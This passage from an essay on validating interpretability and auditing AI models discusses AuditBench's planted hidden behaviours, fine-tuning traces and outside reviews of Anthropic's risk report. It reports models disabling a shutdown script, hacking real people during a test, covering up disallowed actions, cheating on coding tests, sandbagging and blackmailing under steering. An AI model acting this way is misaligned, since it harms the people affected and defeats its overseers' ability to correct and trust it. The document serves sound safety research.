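| Conversations | Stricter | −3.8 points |

Overall, these effects nearly cancel out, but only because steering towards honesty scored 13 points below plain chat. The other four tools average roughly three points above chat. Activation oracles and confession-based steering did best. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the SAE and the logit lens provided little benefit on any group, though each group has only 14 models, so differences of three or four points may not mean much.

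The SAE did help in one case. A target trained on documents expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when discussing specific legislation. The agent discovered this in one of 16 attempts by chatting and in eight of 16 with the SAE. The SAE showed active units for AI governance and criticism of government, and the agent then asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. Activation oracles led to the answer 14 times, and scaffolded text completion 15 times.

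This target was also one of 12 that the researchers had used to tune their tools, including the filter that selected the SAE units shown to the agent. The results for all 56 targets include those 12. Six of the 12 belong to the only group in which white-box tools helped, so some of that gain may come from the tuning.

The comparison between white-box and black-box tools is also uneven. The SAE, the logit lens and the oracles showed the agent activations from 50 fixed, general prompts. The agent could not choose its own prompt, such as one on legislation, and look at the resulting activations, whereas with the scaffolded tools it could suggest a direction and receive 100 new examples. The SAE was also trained on the ordinary Llama, so it may have had no unit for something a target learned later. The results show that these white-box tools were less useful to this agent than the scaffolded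 ones, but not that the activations contained less information.

In another game, on models that deliberately underperform in tests, black-box access was not enough to identify the culprits.

### Evidence that an agent does not use

Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that some tools produced good evidence of a hidden behaviour but did not help the agent find the behaviour. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

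Agents often neglect useful tools. They never called plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Agents with the plain version succeeded only about 15% of the time on behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably exposed. When agents could prefill the target's response, they often supplied an opening that the target would probably have written anyway.

A noisy tool can also distract the agent using it. Targets steered towards honesty often admitted to misbehaviour they did not have, and the agent spent its time on false leads. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with plain chat. Half of the agents with summaries used those questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which the plain-chat agents almost never raised.

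The last reason is that recognising a correct hypothesis is easier than thinking of it. One target cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that only returns the expected test answers. The SAE showed active units for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. That is a good clue for someone who already knows the answer, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

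The gap depends partly on how one measures evidence. In one of the researchers' tests of the tools without an agent, a judge read the true behaviour along with a tool's output and decided whether the output would help an auditor who did not know the behaviour. A judge who knows the answer can greatly overestimate how informative a vague clue is. A tool passed on a given target if at least 10% of its outputs were strong evidence, so an auditor might have to read ten outputs to find one worth following. The researchers also ran a blind version, in which Haiku guessed the behaviour from the tool's output alone, which is a fairer measure of what the tool reveals.

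The gap makes explanations harder to validate, because a low score can mean either that a tool's descriptions are false or that a small agent made poor use of true ones. A stronger agent might make much better use of the same SAE, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of scaffolding to matter less as agents improve.

### Ten guesses and no clean models

AuditBench counts an attempt as successful if any one of up to ten guesses is right, so an agent that reports one real flaw and nine false ones gets full marks. In a real audit, somebody would have to investigate all ten, because no judge would identify the correct one.

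The benchmark also doesn't measure how often the agent reports a hidden behaviour in a model that has none. This false-alarm rate matters most when flaws are rare. Every target has a planted behaviour, and the agent is told this and instructed to keep searching even if it is certain that it has found the answer. The agent doesn't audit an unmodified Llama in any of the 13 set-ups. The researchers did use the unmodified model to confirm that each planted behaviour was stronger than normal, so they could easily have added a test with clean targets.

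Another missing baseline is an agent that guesses without meeting the target. Flattery, deference to users, self-promotion and emotional attachment are well-known worries about chatbots, and all four are among the 14 behaviours. If the judge accepted such guesses, an agent that submitted them every time would score

4/14 ≈ 29%

which is not far below the 35.5% for plain chat. The real agent was evidently doing more than this, because it identified deference to users in only 17 of 64 attempts with plain chat. Lucky guesses also cannot explain why some tools raised the score on the regulation model from one in 16 to 14 or 15. But without this baseline, it is unclear how much of the 35.5% reflects anything the agent learned about its target.

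A wrong guess can still identify a real behaviour, because Llama has its own habits, which the researchers did not remove, and the training added others. An AI model scanned 11,060 of the agent's transcripts for unplanned behaviour and found that in 20.3% of them, the target finished its answer and then wrote the user's reply as well. Nearly all these targets had gone through the stricter concealment training. The researchers traced the problem to a mistake in the training data, where on average 11.2% of examples had a user's message in place of an answer. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. On a special test, the problem fell from 66.3% of responses to 0.6% in the worst-affected model.

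This may be the most realistic audit in the paper, because nobody had planted the flaw or knew about it before the scan revealed it. Correcting the suspected cause made the behaviour disappear, which confirmed the explanation. Neither the scan nor the fix required access to the model's internals.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Planted behaviours may be easier to read from a network than behaviours that arise in ordinary training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found strong evidence of this in 33 altered models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Their method needs a copy of the model from before the alteration:

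1. Run both versions on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text.
2. At each of the first five tokens, subtract the original model's activation in a middle layer from the altered model's.
3. Average the differences over all the texts.

For token j, the result is

δⱼ = average of (h_altered,ⱼ − h_original,ⱼ)

The researchers then translate δ into words, or add it to the altered model's activations and see how its answers change. One model had acquired a preference for cats through training only on sequences of numbers. Its δ translated into "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". With δ added, the model's response to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist included a "cozy cat coffee". The web texts were unrelated to cats, so the alteration had left a constant trace in the activations.

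An AI agent that had these results and could ask the models five questions identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of the altered models. An agent that could ask 50 questions but didn't have the results identified it for 39%. The difference was proportionally larger for specific details, where the agent with the results earned one of the top two grades for 30% of the models and the agent without them did so for 1%. The results alone were enough to identify the general purpose 82% of the time.

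Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cake, a network can reduce its error by representing cake all the time. To test this, they replaced the altered model's value along δ with the original model's. Error on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models tested, as expected if the trace is overfitting, and error on ordinary text fell in two of them. The result for Gemma, the third, was unclear because almost any such replacement did some harm.

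Training a model for general conversation left little or no trace. Mixing in unrelated text also shrank the traces, even at one unrelated text for every ten training documents. With equal amounts, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the general topic. However, mixing also made some models, especially a small Llama, learn the planted facts less well.

These results could explain much of the pattern in AuditBench. Half of the conversations used to plant a behaviour were ordinary ones, which is about the proportion at which Minder's agents failed, and white-box tools gave no clear benefit on those targets. The invented documents, by contrast, were all about PRISM-4 and its behaviour. In the regulation example, SAE units for AI governance were active on general prompts, as a planted trace would cause them to be, although the model showed its bias only when discussing specific laws.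 If a model had learned the same bias from a few thousand scattered examples in ordinary training, those units might activate only when a prompt mentioned a law, and the agent's 50 fixed prompts would then not reveal the bias.

Nobody has directly compared how the same tools perform on the same behaviour when researchers planted it and when it arose by itself. Success on planted behaviour may not transfer, and this common objection is stronger for white-box audits than for most benchmarks because planting leaves a known trace that the tools could be detecting. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend testing tools on many kinds of target.

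### Frontier models without an answer key

Developers also audit their most capable models before releasing them, and no one can look up whether they found everything. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. It argues that unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive, meaning seriously unwanted goals that affect behaviour across a wide range of situations, is very unlikely in either model. As the forum post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* reconstructs it, a large part of the argument runs roughly like this:

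1. The models are unlikely to be able to undermine oversight without leaving evidence.
2. If they had severe, pervasive misalignment, Anthropic's monitoring and assessments would therefore probably have revealed it.
3. Anthropic has not observed it.
4. It is therefore very unlikely.

Everything depends on the second step, because an audit that finds nothing is only as reassuring as its chance of finding a flaw that exists. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has such a flaw, and that an audit detects it with probability s and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance that the model is flawed is

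0.1 × (1 − s) / (0.1 × (1 − s) + 0.9)

With s = 86.6%, the rate for the best tool on AuditBench's easiest targets, the chance falls to about 1.5%. With s = 22.2%, the average over all set-ups on the hardest targets, it falls only to 8%. Nobody knows what s is for a frontier model. Anthropic also has evidence besides audits, including its experience with earlier models and how it trained these models.

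Part of the argument relies on models that Anthropic deliberately trained to be misaligned. According to the forum post, their misbehaviour was not subtle, so the company expects that it would notice similar misbehaviour elsewhere. The post's author finds this argument weak. As with AuditBench, researchers who set out to make a misaligned model may well make an obvious one. The report itself concludes only that misalignment of this kind is "somewhat unlikely".

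Auditors need evidence from a model's internals mainly because a model that recognises a test may behave well until the test is over. Internal tools have contributed to audits of frontier models through the natural language autoencoder descriptions that mentioned suspicion of being tested, and through the direction that researchers subtracted from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations. These are among the tools' most useful contributions, because behavioural tests alone would have missed what they revealed. But researchers have no known answer against which to check whether the descriptions or the direction really concern being tested. The *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

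### What outsiders could check

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. They placed less weight on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the internal version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

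The review checked Anthropic's reasoning more than its evidence, because the reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and could not repeat any of its experiments, including those on model internals. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions and the conclusions did not change. Five days before the review appeared, the company had announced much closer access for METR's staff.

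Reviewers' access to data seems to affect their conclusions. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data for a November review of another part of the same report, on AI systems that speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but concluded that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The extra data may not be the only reason for the sharper disagreement, because the two reviews concern different risks.

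Outsiders can check capabilities without the developer's help. In March, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it could use its own measurements of how long a software task the model could complete. Such measurements help support an argument that a model is too weak to do much harm, but they cannot show what a model would do if it were stronger.

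Outside organisations can also check a model's behaviour by running their own tests. The UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a simulated hacking challenge with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic and the institute published separate investigations. One possible explanation was that the model thought its targets were part of the simulation, in which case telling it otherwise should have reduced the attacks. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the attack rate did not fall. This does not settle what the model believed, since it may have doubted what it was told, but the test could have produced evidence for or against the explanation.

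Transcripts can also show how much an earlier search missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude had broken into real systems during tests. The search found three. While assembling material for METR, Anthropic discovered transcripts that the search had missed, which included a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts. An automated filter passed 9.2 million of these to Claude for review. This scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

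The four known incidents work as a small answer key, and finding all of them is encouraging. But a scan that misses a third of all incidents would still find four out of four about 20% of the time:

(2/3)⁴ ≈ 0.20

Anthropic also knew about the four incidents before it ran the larger scan, and incidents unlike them may be harder to detect.

Claims about a model's internals are harder to corroborate than claims based on transcripts. An outsider can read a transcript and disagree with the company's interpretation of it. To check that a direction represents the model's recognition that it is being tested, an outsider would need the model's activations, the ability to change them, and preferably separately trained tools, because reusing the developer's sparse autoencoder would also reuse its mistakes. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues more broadly that talk of auditing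 is premature while companies do not make structured claims about risk that others could cleanly verify or falsify. An internal finding could be such a claim if a developer stated in advance which direction it would change, in which prompts, and how much the rate of misbehaviour should change, and then let somebody else run the experiment.

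## Which validation problems to tackle first

Researchers largely agree on what is wrong with how they validate explanations, but not on what to fix first. One problem has priority over another if a researcher's next month of work would do more good on it. A very important problem can therefore have low priority if nobody knows how to make progress on it or many people are already trying. Priorities also differ between teams, since a group inside an AI company can study models that nobody else has, while a university group may be better placed to prove theorems.

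Arguments about the order rest on four grounds:

- Harm: how much damage will follow if the problem stays unsolved.
- Measurability: whether researchers can tell that they are making progress.
- Dependence: whether other problems need this one solved first.
- Need for internals: whether black-box methods could solve the problem instead. If they could, interpretability researchers should probably work on something else.

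Casper's case for judging explanations by their engineering value, for example, is mostly an argument from measurability.

### What the whole field lacks

Besides tests for single explanations, Sharkey and colleagues discuss what the field as a whole would need. One suggestion is a set of shared model organisms, a few networks that many teams study in depth, much as biologists have shared the fruit fly. (Safety researchers also use "model organism" for a model with a planted flaw.)

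GPT-2 Small has already become a shared test case by accident. Because so many people studied how it picks "Mary", later teams found weaknesses in the published circuit that a single team would probably have missed. A network chosen for this purpose should also have public training data and several copies trained with different seeds, so that teams can check whether a finding came from the data or from chance.

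Sharkey's review also calls for stress tests against interpretability illusions, which are explanations that look convincing but are false. Each known illusion could be turned into a test for new methods. The BERT neurons seemed to mean one thing in Wikipedia and another in novels, so one test would be to check every description on several datasets. Another, based on the misleading patches in GPT-2, would be to remove the part of a direction that cannot affect later layers. A standard collection of such tests would take fairly little work and would help with nearly every other problem, but it could only cover illusions that are already known.

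Two more items on the list are benchmarks with known answers and comparisons with strong alternatives. Both have advanced since the review first appeared, with *MIB* and AuditBench among the results. Worst-case evaluation has advanced less, apart from the proofs about circuits in small image classifiers. It would reveal failures that an average hides. Suppose an explanation correctly predicts a model's behaviour 99.9% of the time on nine kinds of prompt and 50% of the time on a tenth. If all ten kinds are equally common, the average is

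(9 × 99.9% + 50%) / 10 ≈ 95%

which looks excellent, but the explanation is no better than a coin toss on the tenth kind. That may not matter for a tool that suggests ideas to a researcher. It matters a great deal if the tenth kind is the one in which the model deceives people.

### Starting from concrete safety problems

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues for choosing a safety problem before choosing a method. The Google DeepMind team first picks a "North Star", an intermediate goal toward making advanced AI safe, and then a proxy task that researchers can attempt on today's models. In one project, the goal was to control what a model learns when its training data contains a misleading cue that nobody can remove. In the proxy task, every training example contained the cue, and the researchers had to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. After several ideas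 failed, they succeeded by ablating the unwanted concepts' directions during training.

The argument for this approach is that researchers studying network internals have many chances to fool themselves, and a task with a clear result limits how long they can do so. Even curiosity-driven projects should have a deadline, ideally two weeks, by which the researcher has looked for a proxy task to test the insight. The test result must also matter outside interpretability. For example, showing that steering with a vector built from test-related prompts increases blackmail counts for more than showing that an SAE unit is "causally meaningful" and seems to represent awareness of being tested.

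The team also tries the simplest methods first. In one study, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and learned that the computer would shut down when it asked for the next one. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they stated in the prompt that shutting down took absolute precedence, the model always complied. This test required no access to the model's internals, and it was a reasonable way to validate the explanation because a model trying to keep itself running would have been less likely to obey.

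Nanda and colleagues once hoped to reverse-engineer networks completely, but they now list several obstacles. Networks represent more concepts than their activations have dimensions, and sometimes spread a concept across layers. SAE reconstructions still have large errors that show no sign of disappearing. Networks also compensate for ablated parts, which makes causal experiments harder to interpret. And models increasingly work as agents over many steps, so the process to be explained is much longer. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Nanda said he saw no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

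### Monitoring and the causes of misbehaviour

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. It used to aim mainly to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Two of its priorities are detecting misalignment that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

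The case for monitoring is that models can cause harm and that developers need to examine their internals to understand why. Developers have relied heavily on reading models' written reasoning, which is becoming less informative. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also attacked real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. To prevent similar incidents, investigators need to know what prompted the model to act, and the model's own account may be missing or wrong.

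This makes validation more urgent and harder. An internal monitor is most valuable when a model's words and actions give no sign of trouble, but an alarm is then hard to confirm. Developers could test a monitor on cases where the model wrote down its intentions, while hiding that text from the monitor. A good result would be encouraging, although a model may represent its intentions differently when it doesn't write them down.

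Lindsey's team also relies less on proxy tasks than DeepMind's. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Lindsey finds them useful as a final check but not very helpful along the way. One project began with the vague question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays. After a month or two without a clear goal, the researchers noticed that the direction along which activations varied most seemed to represent that character. This finally gave them something to test, such as whether keeping activations high along this direction made the model harder to manipulate. A proxy task chosen at the start might have led them away from the discovery.

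### The case for complete reverse engineering

*Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, describes a more ambitious programme. Its supporters want to break a model into circuits, describe formally what each one computes, and use the result to predict the model's behaviour in new situations and audit it with high confidence. The entry gives the programme's target as the worst case. The argument for it runs roughly as follows:

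1. To be confident that a model is safe, developers must rule out dangerous behaviour on inputs that nobody has tried.
2. A partial explanation leaves some of the model's computation unexplained.
3. A dangerous mechanism could be in the unexplained part and stay inactive until a rare input triggers it.
4. A partial explanation therefore cannot rule out dangerous behaviour.

The conclusion follows if "rule out" means certainty, but developers could accept less than certainty. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, which is equally likely to be anywhere in the network, and that researchers will recognise it if they explain the part that contains it. If they find nothing after explaining 30% of the network, the chance falls to about 7%, by the same calculation as for a clean audit. If they find nothing after explaining 90%, it falls to about 1%.

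Supporters of complete reverse engineering can reply that a hidden goal is more likely to be in the unexplained part of a network than that part's size suggests, because researchers explain the simple, frequently active parts first and a hidden goal would probably be complex and rarely active. This is a good reply, and it means that a developer should not convert "90% explained" into a level of safety. Barez and colleagues also list false confidence from partial understanding among the field's risks.

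The argument gives researchers a reason to want a complete explanation, but it does not show that they can get one. If they cannot, using the best partial explanation available alongside other safeguards is better than waiting for a complete one. Formal verification of circuits comes closest to the worst-case guarantee in step 1, but it currently covers only small ranges of inputs to small networks.

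### Finding out which questions have one answer

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* would start with identifiability. Its research agenda is to work out which questions about a network have a unique answer, and which kinds of experiment are enough to find it. For example, "Does setting this activation to zero change the diagnosis on this X-ray?" has one answer, which anyone can obtain by running the network, but "Which circuit detects chest drains?" may have thousands.

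If several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well, the one a team reports depends on arbitrary choices, such as its dataset or settings. The explanations may also disagree about new inputs, so the reported one could fail in use. Larger networks and more flexible kinds of explanation make the problem worse, because there are more ways to fit the evidence by accident. Similarly, in a 2020 neuroscience study, different research groups analysed the same brain scans to answer the same question and got different results.

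The paper, like Nanda and colleagues, judges explanations by their usefulness, so they disagree mainly about which problems to tackle first. Putting theory first has two weaknesses. A proof of uniqueness depends on assumptions that researchers still have to check in a trained network, and even a unique answer may not be useful.

### Does success on a proxy mean progress?

Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that success on a proxy task can mislead. In their example, a lie detector that responds only to admissions such as "I should lie now" would score perfectly on a benchmark full of them but miss strategic deception.

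In the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, several steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested but did not make it blackmail anyone more often. A team that measured only what the model said would have counted all of them as successes. Choosing the vector that produced the most blackmail would be no better, since it might simply make the model behave worse. Lindsey's team needed to judge the vectors by whether they suppressed the model's awareness of the test, and treat the rate of misbehaviour as an independent result.

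*The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) raises a different objection to proxy tasks. Interpretability tools require a lot of resources, and researchers compare them with black-box tools that don't. Projects survive if they win this comparison, whether or not they produce any understanding. The paper therefore argues that researchers should choose between understanding a model and improving a score. This is too strict, because some scores do measure understanding. Nanda and colleagues count both the 2025 auditing game and simple predictions as proxy tasks, such as predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from acting deceptively. The objection does hold for tasks that people can complete with a false explanation, as in the experiment with 16 attention heads.

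Barez and colleagues list "the proxy fidelity problem" among the field's open problems. The only direct way to solve it for a given task would be to compare success on the task with success at the real goal. The real goal usually concerns future models, so that comparison comes too late to help researchers choose the task.

### From today's models to stronger ones

Nanda and colleagues expect the first truly dangerous systems to resemble today's language models if they arrive soon, so they study the most capable models available. They are wary of toy networks, GPT-2 Small and models with planted flaws, whose oddities may not carry over. On this view, the shared model organisms that Sharkey's review suggests would have to be much larger, and the community would have to replace them every year or two. Replacing them that often would defeat much of their purpose, because GPT-2 Small's circuit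 became a useful warning only after years of study.

A method that is useful on current models can also stop being useful on later ones. Reading Gemini's reasoning was enough to explain its resistance to shutdown in 2025, but Lindsey gives good reasons to expect less from that method with newer models. Nanda allows for this by advising researchers to move on to harder methods when simple ones fail. But the failure can be hard to notice, because written reasoning can look complete even when the model has done the important part without writing it down. A researcher who stopped at a convincing explanation would then never try the harder method.

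It doesn't follow that foundational work ages better. Improving SAE reconstruction was foundational work too, and DeepMind's team learned little from it.

### Can foundations wait?

DeepMind's team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and gives extra weight to the next two to five. Anyone who shares that schedule will hesitate to start an open-ended research programme. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* thought planning this way would rule out the most important discoveries, because Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Others replied that most progress comes from small steps. The team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but believes too many already do, because they enjoy it.

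That disagreement is about how much of each kind of work to do, so there is room for both. Foundational tasks also vary greatly in size. Running a method on 20 random copies of a network takes little effort for a small model and can prevent a false discovery this month, so there is no good reason to put it off. A general theory of identifiability might take decades. An experiment need not wait for that theory if its question already has a definite answer, such as whether pasting a drain onto an X-ray changes the diagnosis. The theory matters more before a team spends a year searching for a single circuit behind some behaviour.

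### Ranking three problems

The four grounds favour different problems. The scores below, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), are rough judgements meant to show how the order of the problems depends on the weight given to each ground.

| Problem | Harm | Measurability | Dependence | Need for internals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious features that nobody suspects | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| Concepts without labels | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 13 |
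| Audits without an answer key | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 12 |

Unsuspected spurious features already cause mistakes in medical and other systems, but the damage from each one is usually limited. Researchers can plant such features without telling investigators what they are, then count how many the investigators find. Black-box tools can propose and test many surface patterns in text, so examining the network's internals is mainly needed for features that people would struggle to put into words.

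Concepts without labels do little direct harm at present. They score 5 for dependence because an auditor or a doctor looking for an unknown flaw may have to interpret a unit that matches no familiar concept. Progress is very hard to measure. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) selected neurons as detectors of harmful text without training on labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels. That comparison was possible only because people can label harmful text, which they couldn't do for a concept that nobody recognises.

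A failed audit of a highly capable model could do the most harm. Planting flaws in models gives some measure of how well audits work, but success at finding planted flaws may not transfer to real ones. Black-box methods can do some of the auditing, and they were the best tools on AuditBench. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* also reported in January 2026 that its pre-release audits could catch a model trained to sabotage the company openly. A model that hides its aims is harder to catch. Behaviour can mislead even without intent to deceive, since Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested for removing hazardous knowledge appeared to hide it instead.

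With equal weights, concepts without labels come first, but only by a point. Counting one ground three times changes the order:

| Ground counted three times | Spurious features | Concepts | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 17 | 17 | 22 |
| Measurability | 19 | 15 | 16 |
| Dependence | 15 | 23 | 14 |
| Need for internals | 15 | 23 | 20 |

Lindsey's reasons combine harm with the need for internals. Giving both criteria triple weight puts audits first with 30 points, ahead of concepts with 27 and spurious features with 21. DeepMind's reasons combine harm with measurability. Tripling those two instead puts audits and spurious features almost level, at 26 and 25, with concepts far behind at 19. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues from dependence, which favours concepts without labels.

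Adding the scores has a flaw, however. It lets a problem come first even if nobody can tell whether they are making progress, or if a cheaper method would solve it. Multiplying by those two scores avoids this:

priority = (harm + dependence) × measurability × need for internals

Audits now come first with 48, followed by spurious features with 40 and concepts with 35. The scores still add harm and dependence, because solving a problem both prevents damage directly and helps solve other problems.

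Under this rule, raising measurability for concepts without labels from 1 to 2 matters more than any other one-point change, because it doubles their score to 70 and moves them into first place. Even a crude test would therefore be worth considerable effort. For example, researchers could train a network on images in which a faint mathematical pattern predicts the label. They could then ask investigators who haven't been told about the pattern to find the units that respond to it and predict which new images will activate them. The researchers would know the correct answer, and the investigators couldn't reach it by guessing a familiar concept. Because the pattern is planted, a method that found it might still miss the unfamiliar concepts that a network learns by itself.
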